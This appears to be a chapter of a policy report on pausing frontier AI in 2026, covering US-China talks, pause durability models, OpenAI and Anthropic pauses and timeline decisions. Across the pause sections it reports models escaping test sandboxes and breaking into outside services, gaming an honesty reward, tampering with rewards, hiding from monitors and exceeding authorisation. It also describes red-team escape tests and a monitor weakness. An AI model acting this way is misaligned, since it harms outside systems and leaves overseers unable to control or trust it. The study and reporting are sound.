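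On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, reports that Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI always under human control.

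The day after the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also called the American technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thought progress would be much easier on farm trade than on AI or chips.

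Neither government has publicly committed to slower AI development. An incident channel and shared testing methods could still be useful first steps, and they resemble the early stages Scher and colleagues propose.

American chip restrictions could help or hurt a future agreement. In Gan's model, a follower with less computing power takes longer to catch up, which gives the leader more time to respond to cheating. But the restrictions also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, tracking new chips will depend more on its cooperation.

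### How the arrival date affects an agreement

A six-month lead could decide who gets human-level AI first if it is close, but today's lead is a poor predictor of who will be ahead if it is thirty years away. Short timelines therefore make cheating on an agreement to slow down more tempting, and leave less time to set up inspections.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes building an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to halt AI development, and deciding later whether to use it. Governments that disagree about the risk could still agree to build it, because the monitoring involved would also help against terrorism and other security threats. The switch would also let them respond faster if they became more worried.

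If human-level AI is far off, governments have time to build a system of inspections, but an agreement to slow down has to last much longer. *Agreements Have a Clock* models two countries that stop improving AI while their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months. The longer the pause has lasted, the faster the country that is behind can catch up if it secretly restarts. It needs 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years.

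The less time a country has to respond to cheating, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. In Gan's example, this happens after about 19 months. If both countries also commit to safety research that the other can verify, the agreement lasts 25.5 months, and if monitoring costs half as much, it lasts nearly 32. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never works. None of these versions lasts as long as the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's "Plan A". The inputs are illustrative, so the exact months mean little, but the problem applies to any agreement that lets computing power keep growing.

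Limiting the production of new chips would help an agreement last longer, but it would leave people with less computing power for running the AI they already use. Developers might still improve algorithms in secret. If human-level AI arrives in 2055, a treaty that started in 2028 and collapsed in 2031 would have little benefit beyond giving governments experience with inspections.

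## What the slowdowns of 2026 show

No treaty has slowed AI development, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each halted parts of their work. Their pauses show that a leading company can stop some of its frontier training for weeks and remain a leader. It is much less clear whether the pauses made anyone safer, and there is no good evidence that they slowed the field.

### The letter of 2023

More than 30,000 people eventually signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter requesting a six-month halt, but no major laboratory agreed to it. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, so it may have met the request for a while by accident. He also complained that the letter lacked technical nuance. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, which it later claimed was better than GPT-4. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched a new AI company, xAI, a few months later.

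The letter asked companies to stop because of what future models might do, and to spend the time writing shared safety rules, which no company could do alone. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a more ordinary reason to stop. Their models had broken into other organisations' computers, and the companies knew roughly which systems needed repair.

### What the companies stopped

Most of the 2026 pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks in practice environments and receives rewards for success.

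| Company and time | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Faulty practice environments appeared faster than staff could check them | Changes to its RL environments | About a month | A rebuilt review process |
| OpenAI, July–August | A break-in by its models, and signs that Astra might be a very capable hacker | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Tighter security and monitoring |
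| OpenAI, July–August | The same | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic, July–August | Break-ins by its models during hacking tests | Hacking tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks for the RL environments | New automatic monitors, though some environments stayed paused |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained access to the internet | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Repairs and a block on internet access |
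| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra was not good enough at staying within its authority | Release of that model | Permanent | A successor came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, but a higher standard for the next generation | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Still in force in early December |

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's first pause followed an incident in July in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a second reason. Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the break-in, showed early signs of crossing the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)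 suggested that this could be the first time a frontier laboratory had committed to slowing one of its models over such concerns. A White House official said that OpenAI had told the government voluntarily.

OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then let each kind of work resume once it met new rules. Staff isolated risky work from the internet and extended the automatic monitoring of what models do. If the monitors raise the most serious kind of alarm, staff are now expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The large run restarted on 28 August, but some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September, when OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026).

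Anthropic had slowed some of its work months earlier, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which had learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In April it froze its RL environments for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10% of those in use as faulty and restored them only after fixing them. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions this reassignment alongside the response to the summer's incidents, but most teams had finished that work by early summer.

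Those incidents led to a second round of slowdowns. Anthropic's models had gained access to real computer systems during hacking tests, mostly because somebody had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic then paused the tests and the riskier RL environments while it built a monitor that blocks escape attempts. The public learned about this on 31 August, after most of the training had resumed.

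OpenAI's September pause was shorter but broader, because this time the company also stopped using its frontier models internally. It began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. During the eleven-day pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account, in which agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had used and restarted training on 1 October, but did not announce the restart until 23 October.

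The November delay is different because no accident prompted it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that stopping AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", but that companies need to slow down enough to get through the current stage safely. Anthropic therefore postponed pre-training its next model from November to January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers have moved from capability work to safety, security and monitoring, and over 100 more employees are to follow. Smaller experiments have continued, and Amodei accepts that they will make up some of the lost time.

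Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a new frontier model and using it to improve the next one. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days. Researchers can presumably keep using the previous model, so they lose only two weeks of the new model's advantage over it. The wait is a very weak limit on AI doing AI research, but it is the only limit in the table's period that a company has aimed directly at recursive self-improvement.

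OpenAI's leaders responded the same day with their own essay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that they proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, which would change over time. The proposal was for the whole industry and did not include a delay like Anthropic's.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. The only figure it published is for monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Monitoring continues to use this computing power after a pause in training ends.

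Anthropic has not published a total either. At its recent computing spending rate of nearly $10 billion a quarter, leaving every chip idle for the six-week delay would waste about $4.6 billion, which is a rough ceiling on the delay's computing cost. The real loss must be far smaller because the same chips serve customers and run experiments.

Losing position in the race probably matters more to both companies. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts their lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. By his figures, a company could go through a few delays of this length before losing its lead over American rivals.

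Investors have not abandoned either company. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November, and OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). But Anthropic's sale came eleven days before Amodei published his essay, so it doesn't show how investors reacted to the essay. Both companies' valuations also depend on years of expected profits, which a few lost weeks would hardly change.

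### Did AI progress slow down?

Customers would barely have noticed the September pause. During the pause, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. It had presumably finished training these models before the pause began. GPT-6.1 Terra followed on 26 October.

The most capable models took longer. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about eleven weeks later. It had shelved the version in between on about 28 September, so customers waited at most seven extra weeks for an upgrade. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been better than the shelved version, in which case progress was delayed by less time than the release was.

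The Epoch Capabilities Index can't settle the question. If OpenAI made no progress during its two-week and 11-day pauses, it lost 25 days, or about 7% of a year's progress. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was far too uncertain to reveal an effect of that size. The index also dates progress by when models are released, often months after they were trained. No known analysis compares the index before and after the pauses, and a useful comparison will probably require several more releases. Even then, we won't know what OpenAI would have released without the pauses.

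It is also hard to tell whether rivals gained from the pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training between late July and the end of August, so neither could take full advantage of the other's pause, although nothing suggests that they planned this. By November OpenAI had paused twice and still claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of professional work. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their models during tests. There is too little public information to tell whether Google, Meta or Chinese developers caught up at all during the pauses.

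Anthropic's six-week delay may also set it back by much less than six weeks. It is still doing research and shows no sign of having stopped adding chips, so it will probably start pre-training in January with better methods and more computing power than it had in November.

### Did anyone become safer?

OpenAI has the most impressive test results. Researchers gave models the hardest tasks from the hacking test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, and planted targets that a model could attack instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, tried to reach these targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried. Astra also refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests disguised to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol.

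The August pause probably contributed little to Astra's better behaviour. OpenAI attributes the improvement to several long-running lines of research, including changes to pre-training, which came before the pause. Scoring zero on a test is also less reassuring if a model can tell it is being tested or can conceal what it is doing, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted Astra is better at hiding.

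Later events also suggest that the August repairs were incomplete. OpenAI restarted its large run on 28 August under stricter rules, and about three weeks later a research model got onto the internet. Then GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of the company's standard for "staying within scope and authorization", which OpenAI had praised in the previous Astra. But OpenAI says it contained the September incident, and it held back a model it could have sold. Both may be signs that the company had learned something since July.

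The September pause had more definite results. The agents found real flaws, and OpenAI repaired them. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other organisations use, so the work made some outsiders safer too. But the company chose the tests and judged the results itself. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but a determined agent might still find a difficult one. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had separately found a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when they published their findings in October.

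Anthropic's figure of 18,000 vulnerabilities fixed during its current delay is even harder to interpret. It may include thousands of trivial faults, and an attacker needs only one serious flaw that the company missed.

Anthropic has better evidence that the work it did during its April freeze was useful. Its researchers trained a model on 80 real RL environments that other models had cheated in or that reviewers had found easy to cheat in. In simulations, the model then broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. If faulty environments can do this much damage, a month spent removing them was probably worthwhile.

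However, the experiment exaggerates the benefit of the freeze because it used only environments with known faults, whereas a little over 10% of those in normal training were faulty. A fairer test would train one model on the environments as they were in March and another on the repaired set. The freeze also didn't prevent the summer's incidents. Anthropic thinks the remaining faults may have contributed to them, and has since acknowledged that its audits before release gave no warning of such severe misbehaviour.

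None of these results measures the risk of an AI catastrophe. By the earlier calculation, a year's delay breaks even for people alive now if it cuts that risk by 0.75 percentage points, assuming AI would prevent nearly all deaths. A two-week delay therefore has to cut the risk by about 0.03 points, and a six-week delay by about 0.09. The pauses may well have achieved that, since they probably delayed the field as a whole by less than their full length and led to fixes for some serious weaknesses. But no test of a model's behaviour could detect a 0.03-point change in the risk, so people will judge the benefit mostly by what they already believe about the danger.

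### A few weeks and several years

The summer and September pauses were mostly repair work. Each company had a list of things to fix and could restart when it was satisfied. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2060 could support these pauses for the same reason they would support a recall of cars with faulty brakes, so we can learn little from those pauses about the argument from arrival dates. Anthropic's 14-day wait makes sense mainly to people who think AI may soon take over AI research.

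A joint slowdown lasting several years would raise problems that didn't come up in these cases. Engineers can close an open internet connection in a day, but nobody has a list of repairs that would make superintelligence safe, so companies and governments would have to argue about when to end the slowdown. Investors who tolerate an eleven-day delay might leave if it lasted two years. There was no visible jump after OpenAI's pauses, but two weeks is too short to build up much of an overhang, so a longer halt might still end in one.

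Verification would also be harder. Outsiders learned of the 2026 pauses from the companies, sometimes weeks late, and the companies themselves decided when it was safe to resume. That may be tolerable for a voluntary pause, which a company has little reason to fake, but rivals that had stopped on condition that everyone else did would want to inspect each other's data centres.

Anthropic's current delay could provide somewhat better evidence because the company chose it without being forced to by an accident. Amodei has promised to extend it if security and alignment work isn't good enough by January. By then GPT-6.2 Astra will have been on sale for about two months, so waiting longer would cost Anthropic more than the first six weeks did.

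## What each belief about arrival dates recommends

People who expect human-level AI within a few years mostly want far longer delays than the pauses of 2026, which lasted weeks. Their proposals range from an extra year or two to a permanent ban. People who expect it decades from now would rather help society adopt AI and cope with its faults. Anyone unsure of the date can prepare for a slowdown without starting one yet, but this works only if somebody notices in time that human-level AI is close.

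### Amodei's extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent the time on alignment. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time had little ability to deceive people and could not act coherently in the world. Studying them to make later AI safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. This is the argument for a late pause, with the added claim that the period when a pause would be valuable has already begun.

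His most urgent worry was that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. That would be between March and September 2027. In a post about competition with China, Anthropic wrote that it expects "transformative AI systems" to arrive by 2028.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, to check how a company trains its models and how the finished models behave. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step alone. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He says some such agreements would need government support to be legal, presumably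 because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would meanwhile keep restricting China's access to advanced chips so that a slowdown didn't let China overtake the United States.

In November, Amodei added an outline for legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to independent tests and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set the overall pace of frontier AI development and limit how fast AI can improve itself, with a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build better ones.

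The best objection to these measures is that they would probably not gain the year or two he wants. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of the wait if it applied to every improved AI model from January 2027. AI that can take over AI research would arrive about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive 3.5 to 5 months later. Anthropic's own 14-day wait, if the company kept it up throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low.

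These are medians from wide ranges, and another model could produce quite different estimates. But if they are roughly right, even the longer wait gains less than half of the shortest delay Amodei asked for, and the rest would have to come from other limits on the pace of progress.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but changed this to 85 after reading that the wait would be 14 days for each generation of Claude. Häggström himself wants to stop the car. He assumes that recursive self-improvement would need six more generations to reach a decisive level, so the waits would add up to 84 days.

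The argument over days rests on a disagreement about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks this would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require an international deal. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei must believe careful operation and moderate caution will be enough, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of setting an example from the front of the race. Nobody has good evidence about how long alignment will take. Lifland still calls Amodei's plan a step in the right direction, so for people with short timelines his objection is a reason to ask for more rather than to reject the plan.

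Governments were less welcoming. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered the September essay with "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance. This reaction was predictable because the plan included chip restrictions.

### Plan A

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, had already published a much longer plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In its scenario, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The group recommends this "Plan A" but does not predict that governments will follow it. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* gives the main dates, and *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes how the pause begins.

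1. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop training new models, and the rest of the world joins them. Each country declares its AI computing infrastructure, and inspectors check that the chips only run existing models.
2. By 2030 most countries belong to a consortium that manages AI development. Companies make all their AI research public, which lets dozens of them catch up with the frontier.
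3. From 2030 to 2035 people put AI to wider use, but its abilities may not exceed those of the top human experts. By 2035 AI does about 85% of all work, the economy is doubling every year, and each American receives about $1 million a year from the government.
4. From 2035 to 2039 the limit stays in place while researchers learn to train honest AI reliably and to verify that they have succeeded.
5. From 2040 governments relax the limit, and developers move on to superintelligence.

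The countries also enter what the group calls "mutually assured compute destruction", which seems to mean that each could destroy the others' data centres if the deal collapsed.

For most of the eleven years, therefore, Plan A would limit AI's capability rather than halt its progress. If a ten-year delay postponed all of AI's medical benefits, and AI would otherwise end nearly all deaths, the delay would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 7.5 percentage points to leave people alive now no worse off. ITmedia reports that Kokotajlo's group puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10–30%, so Plan A would have to remove between a quarter and three-quarters of that risk. But the plan lets AI as good as the best medical researchers work throughout the 2030s, so the medical loss would probably be much smaller.

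The group considered a complete and permanent pause, which it calls Plan S, but rejected it because the pause would probably collapse within years or decades, and the race would then resume, perhaps in a worse political climate. The chance that somebody would build superintelligence in secret would also grow the longer the pause lasted. Plan A has a milder form of the same problem, since it holds AI at one level for about five years while the world's wealth grows extraordinarily fast. In Gan's model, agreements to stand still did not last that long.

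Semafor's columnist thought the plan read "a bit like a fairy tale" in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post objected more specifically that, by 2028, American politicians would have to accept both that superintelligence is coming and that it can't be separated from relations with China, and that a government that believed this might simply take over the AI companies. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has said anything that suggests it is close to such a deal.

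In its November update, the group gave roughly even odds that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If it does, a deal in 2029 would come too late to do most of what Plan A is for. Lifland now wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without letting China win. This plan fits the newer forecast better, but a pause by the United States alone would use up some of the lead over China that the fallback plan needs.

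### The Sanders and Casar bill

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. The agency would monitor frontier systems, supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and make developers remove dangerous abilities. People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison. According to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar said the bill would also immediately stop AI from developing new AI in place of humans. That limit is far stricter than Anthropic's 14-day wait.

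The sponsors' summary of the bill to ban artificial superintelligence mentions no arrival date. Their reasons, given in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, are mostly the summer's break-ins and the companies' earlier promises to stop if they could no longer develop AI safely. Some supporters seem to care more about the size of the risk than about the date. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Someone who believes that has reason to support a ban whether superintelligence is three or thirty years away.

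The definition of superintelligence needs work. The summary's version includes any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The Orlando Advocate's version requires a system to exceed human performance in most domains. The summary's broader wording would ban human-level AI, and a prosecutor could argue that it covers models already on sale. A permanent ban that broad would also give up most of advanced AI's benefits instead of postponing them, which would be very hard to justify to people who consider only the interests of those alive now.

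A more serious problem is that the United States would pause even if no one else did, and even without the international agreements and export controls that Sanders and Casar want. The pause would last until the agency had opened and written its rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, and many of its rules took longer. If the American lead is only about six months, the pause would probably outlast it and let developers whom the agency could not regulate move ahead.

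The bill polls well but has little chance in the current Congress. It will probably matter mainly as a starting point for later bills. A version that used a narrower definition and required a pause only if China also paused would meet the two objections above.

### If human-level AI is decades away

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case that AI will change the world slowly. They think AI is important, and compare it with electricity and the internet. But they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and changes in how people work. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners had rebuilt them around electric motors, which took decades. Adoption is even slower in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore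 expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if the methods improve quickly.

They mainly recommend resilience, meaning that society should become better at absorbing harm and recovering from it. For example, defenders could use AI to find weaknesses in software before attackers do, and governments could collect accident reports and protect whistleblowers. They also want governments to help people adopt AI well. They oppose policies that would keep powerful AI in a few hands, because such policies concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few companies' security. They argue that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures against superintelligence will do much more harm than good.

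*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes what a late arrival might be like. If AI fully automated AI research only in 2045, governments and companies would have used today's kind of AI for many years. Science and philosophy would have had almost two more decades to advance, and the final stage of progress would probably be slower. Some projects that would be nearly useless before a 2027 arrival would have time to produce results, such as teaching students about AI safety, helping candidates for state office who may later reach national office, and building up AI safety research in China. Forethought weakly expects the spread of AI before 2045 to do more good than harm, though AI could help people make propaganda and biological weapons as well as defences.

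The main weakness in Narayanan and Kapoor's case is that slow adoption in other fields may not slow AI research. An AI company doesn't have to wait for hospitals to reorganise before it uses a new model to build the next one. METR's findings suggest that this feedback has begun at Anthropic, though the evidence from OpenAI is weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected companies to have commercial reasons to control their AI, since unreliable products sell badly. But most of the break-ins of 2026 happened during the companies' own tests and training, where commercial pressure is weaker. In Narayanan and Kapoor's favour, Amodei himself says the Hugging Face attack did very little economic damage, and the repairs that followed were much like those a policy of resilience would involve.

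### Preparing without slowing down

Someone who takes both kinds of forecast seriously can look for steps that would be useful in either case. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter, want the tools for pacing to exist, but they don't have to agree on when, or whether, to use them. The proposal for an "Off Switch" is based on the same reasoning.

Some of the necessary tools are ordinary. Governments would need to know where the large groups of AI chips are, have some legal power to stop a training run, and have embedded outside evaluators who can see how fast unreleased models are improving. Those evaluators are the clearest example of a measure that someone with long timelines wouldn't regret, because they would also catch the careless security that led to this year's break-ins. Incident reporting is another. Amodei and Lifland want companies to disclose serious incidents,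 and Narayanan and Kapoor also favour such reports, though these people agree on very little else about AI's future.

Preparation has its own risks. A government that can halt AI development may do so for bad reasons, or keep the halt in place long after the reason for it has gone. It might also mistake having a plan for taking action. But measures like a register of chips don't delay medical treatment, so they don't need to lower the risk from AI by much to be worthwhile.

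### A worked decision

To see what the ability to wait could be worth, suppose a government puts a 30% chance on human-level AI arriving in 3 years, 40% on 12 years and 30% on 30 years. For people alive now, the invented risk curve and a break-even of 0.75 points imply that a year's delay has a net benefit equal to avoiding 0.83 points of catastrophe risk if arrival is 3 years away, and 0.12 points if it is 12 years away. If arrival is 30 years away, the delay does net harm equal to adding 0.49 points. All of these numbers are illustrative.

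If the government slows down regardless, the expected gain is

0.3 × 0.83 + 0.4 × 0.12 − 0.3 × 0.49 ≈ 0.15 points.

Suppose instead that a reliable signal will show whether arrival is distant, and the government slows AI only if it isn't. The last term disappears, and the gain doubles to about 0.30 points. The table repeats the calculation for people with other beliefs.

| Chance of arrival in 3, 12 and 30 years | Slow down regardless | Slow down only if arrival is not distant |
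|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 10% | +0.56 | +0.61 |
| 30%, 40%, 30% | +0.15 | +0.30 |
| 5%, 25%, 70% | −0.27 | +0.07 |

People who are nearly sure that human-level AI is close gain little from waiting for a signal, because they already know what they would do. Someone who thinks it is probably distant should refuse to slow down now but still want the ability to do so later. The 0.07 points in the last row are equivalent to about six million lives, which would justify employing many inspectors.

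On a longtermist view, a year's delay is worthwhile at all three dates, so a signal wouldn't change the decision, and waiting for one only risks missing the chance to slow down. Two people with the same beliefs about when human-level AI will arrive could therefore disagree about whether to act now or prepare, depending on how much weight they give future generations.

### When the signal is late or wrong

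A signal is most likely to come too late when human-level AI is close, which is also when a delay is worth most. Suppose the government always gets the signal in time if arrival is 12 years away, but may not if it is 3 years away. Waiting for the signal is then better than slowing down without it only if the signal comes in time in at least about two-fifths of the 3-year cases.

A late signal might also leave time for only a shorter delay. If the government could delay AI by only six months instead of a year in the near case, the expected gain would fall from about 0.30 to 0.17 points, which is hardly better than slowing down regardless. The signal also helps only if the government can act on it. If a joint slowdown takes three years to organise, as one supporter of a pause guessed, and human-level AI is three years away, the organising has to start before there is any signal.

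The signal could also raise false alarms or miss real danger. If it is wrong equally often in all three cases, it has to be right about two-thirds of the time to beat slowing down regardless. The record of forecasts isn't encouraging. A government that had followed the AI Futures Project's forecasts would have prepared to slow down in 2025, relaxed in January 2026 and panicked by November. METR's measurement is better evidence than most forecasts, but still very uncertain.

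A government could reduce these errors by choosing the trigger in advance. It might, for example, decide to slow down if embedded evaluators at two companies found that AI was doing most of the research without people. This finding would be harder to dispute than a forecast, and one company's unusual results could not trigger a slowdown. A false alarm also does less harm if the government reviews the slowdown often. If it discovers after three months that human-level AI is distant, the loss is about a quarter of that from a full year's slowdown. The government may be unable to correct for a missed danger later, so it makes sense to set the trigger somewhat too low.

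### Which date to work on

A late signal does the most damage when human-level AI is near. Some people therefore argue that everyone worried about AI should work as though it were near, since we can put off preparing for 2045 but not for 2027. They add that few others are preparing for such an early date, and that the risk of AI taking over is higher if human-level AI arrives then.

Forethought thinks the argument is incomplete. It defines a strategy's "leverage" as the impact the strategy would have if a particular timeline were true. People deciding what to work on should multiply this leverage by the probability of that timeline. Forethought compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

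The leverage of work that prevents an AI takeover depends on how much the work lowers the risk and how good the future would be if no takeover happened. The second part matters because there is less point in surviving if a dictator then controls everything. Two researchers, Mia and Will, estimated it by multiplying the probabilities that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up with almost all the world's resources, that humanity avoids other catastrophes, that enough people in power have good values, and that society thinks and bargains well enough to act on those values.

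| Date of automated AI research | Value of the future without a takeover: Mia | Will |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.16 | 0.042 |

(Forethought prints Mia's last figure as 0.14, but her four probabilities multiply to 0.16. Will's prints as 0.043. Neither correction changes the order of the dates for Mia or the main conclusion.)

An arrival in 2035 comes out best for both. If AI automates research by 2027, they expect very rapid progress that could let a few people seize power. If it does so in 2045, they think China is much more likely to lead, which they believe would make extreme concentration of power more likely. By their figures, lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as lowering it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

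Forethought believes experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably plan for AI arriving soon. It suggests that donors should probably plan for about 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. It tentatively suggests that people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, plan for even later dates. Their work only matters if humanity avoids an AI takeover, which Forethought thinks is more likely when AI arrives late.

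The probability of each arrival date can outweigh all this. By Mia's figures, a researcher who puts 20% on 2027 and 40% on 2035 would have to lower the risk about 2.6 times as much in the 2027 case as in the 2035 case to prefer working on it. Someone who moved most of their probability to 2027 after METR's study would need a much smaller advantage, although they would have less time left than when Forethought published in January.

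Forethought doesn't claim its numbers are reliable. Mia's and Will's estimates for 2027 differ almost fivefold, and they write that 2027 could have come first if they had done the exercise on a different day. But the idea that leverage also depends on what happens after the danger has passed could be right even if the figures are wrong.

The table also isn't an argument for delaying AI until 2035. Forethought compares worlds where AI research turns out to be easy with worlds where it turns out to be hard, and in the hard worlds progress will probably also be slower at the end. A deliberate slowdown doesn't make the research harder, and progress could even jump when the slowdown ended. The comparison does raise the question of who would control advanced AI after a delay, which the risk curve doesn't cover. A government that slowed its companies down and then finished the work in secret could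 lower the risk of an AI takeover but raise the risk of a human one. Plan A is meant to prevent this by making all AI research public and letting many companies reach the frontier, whereas a 60-day wait between models does very little to prevent it.
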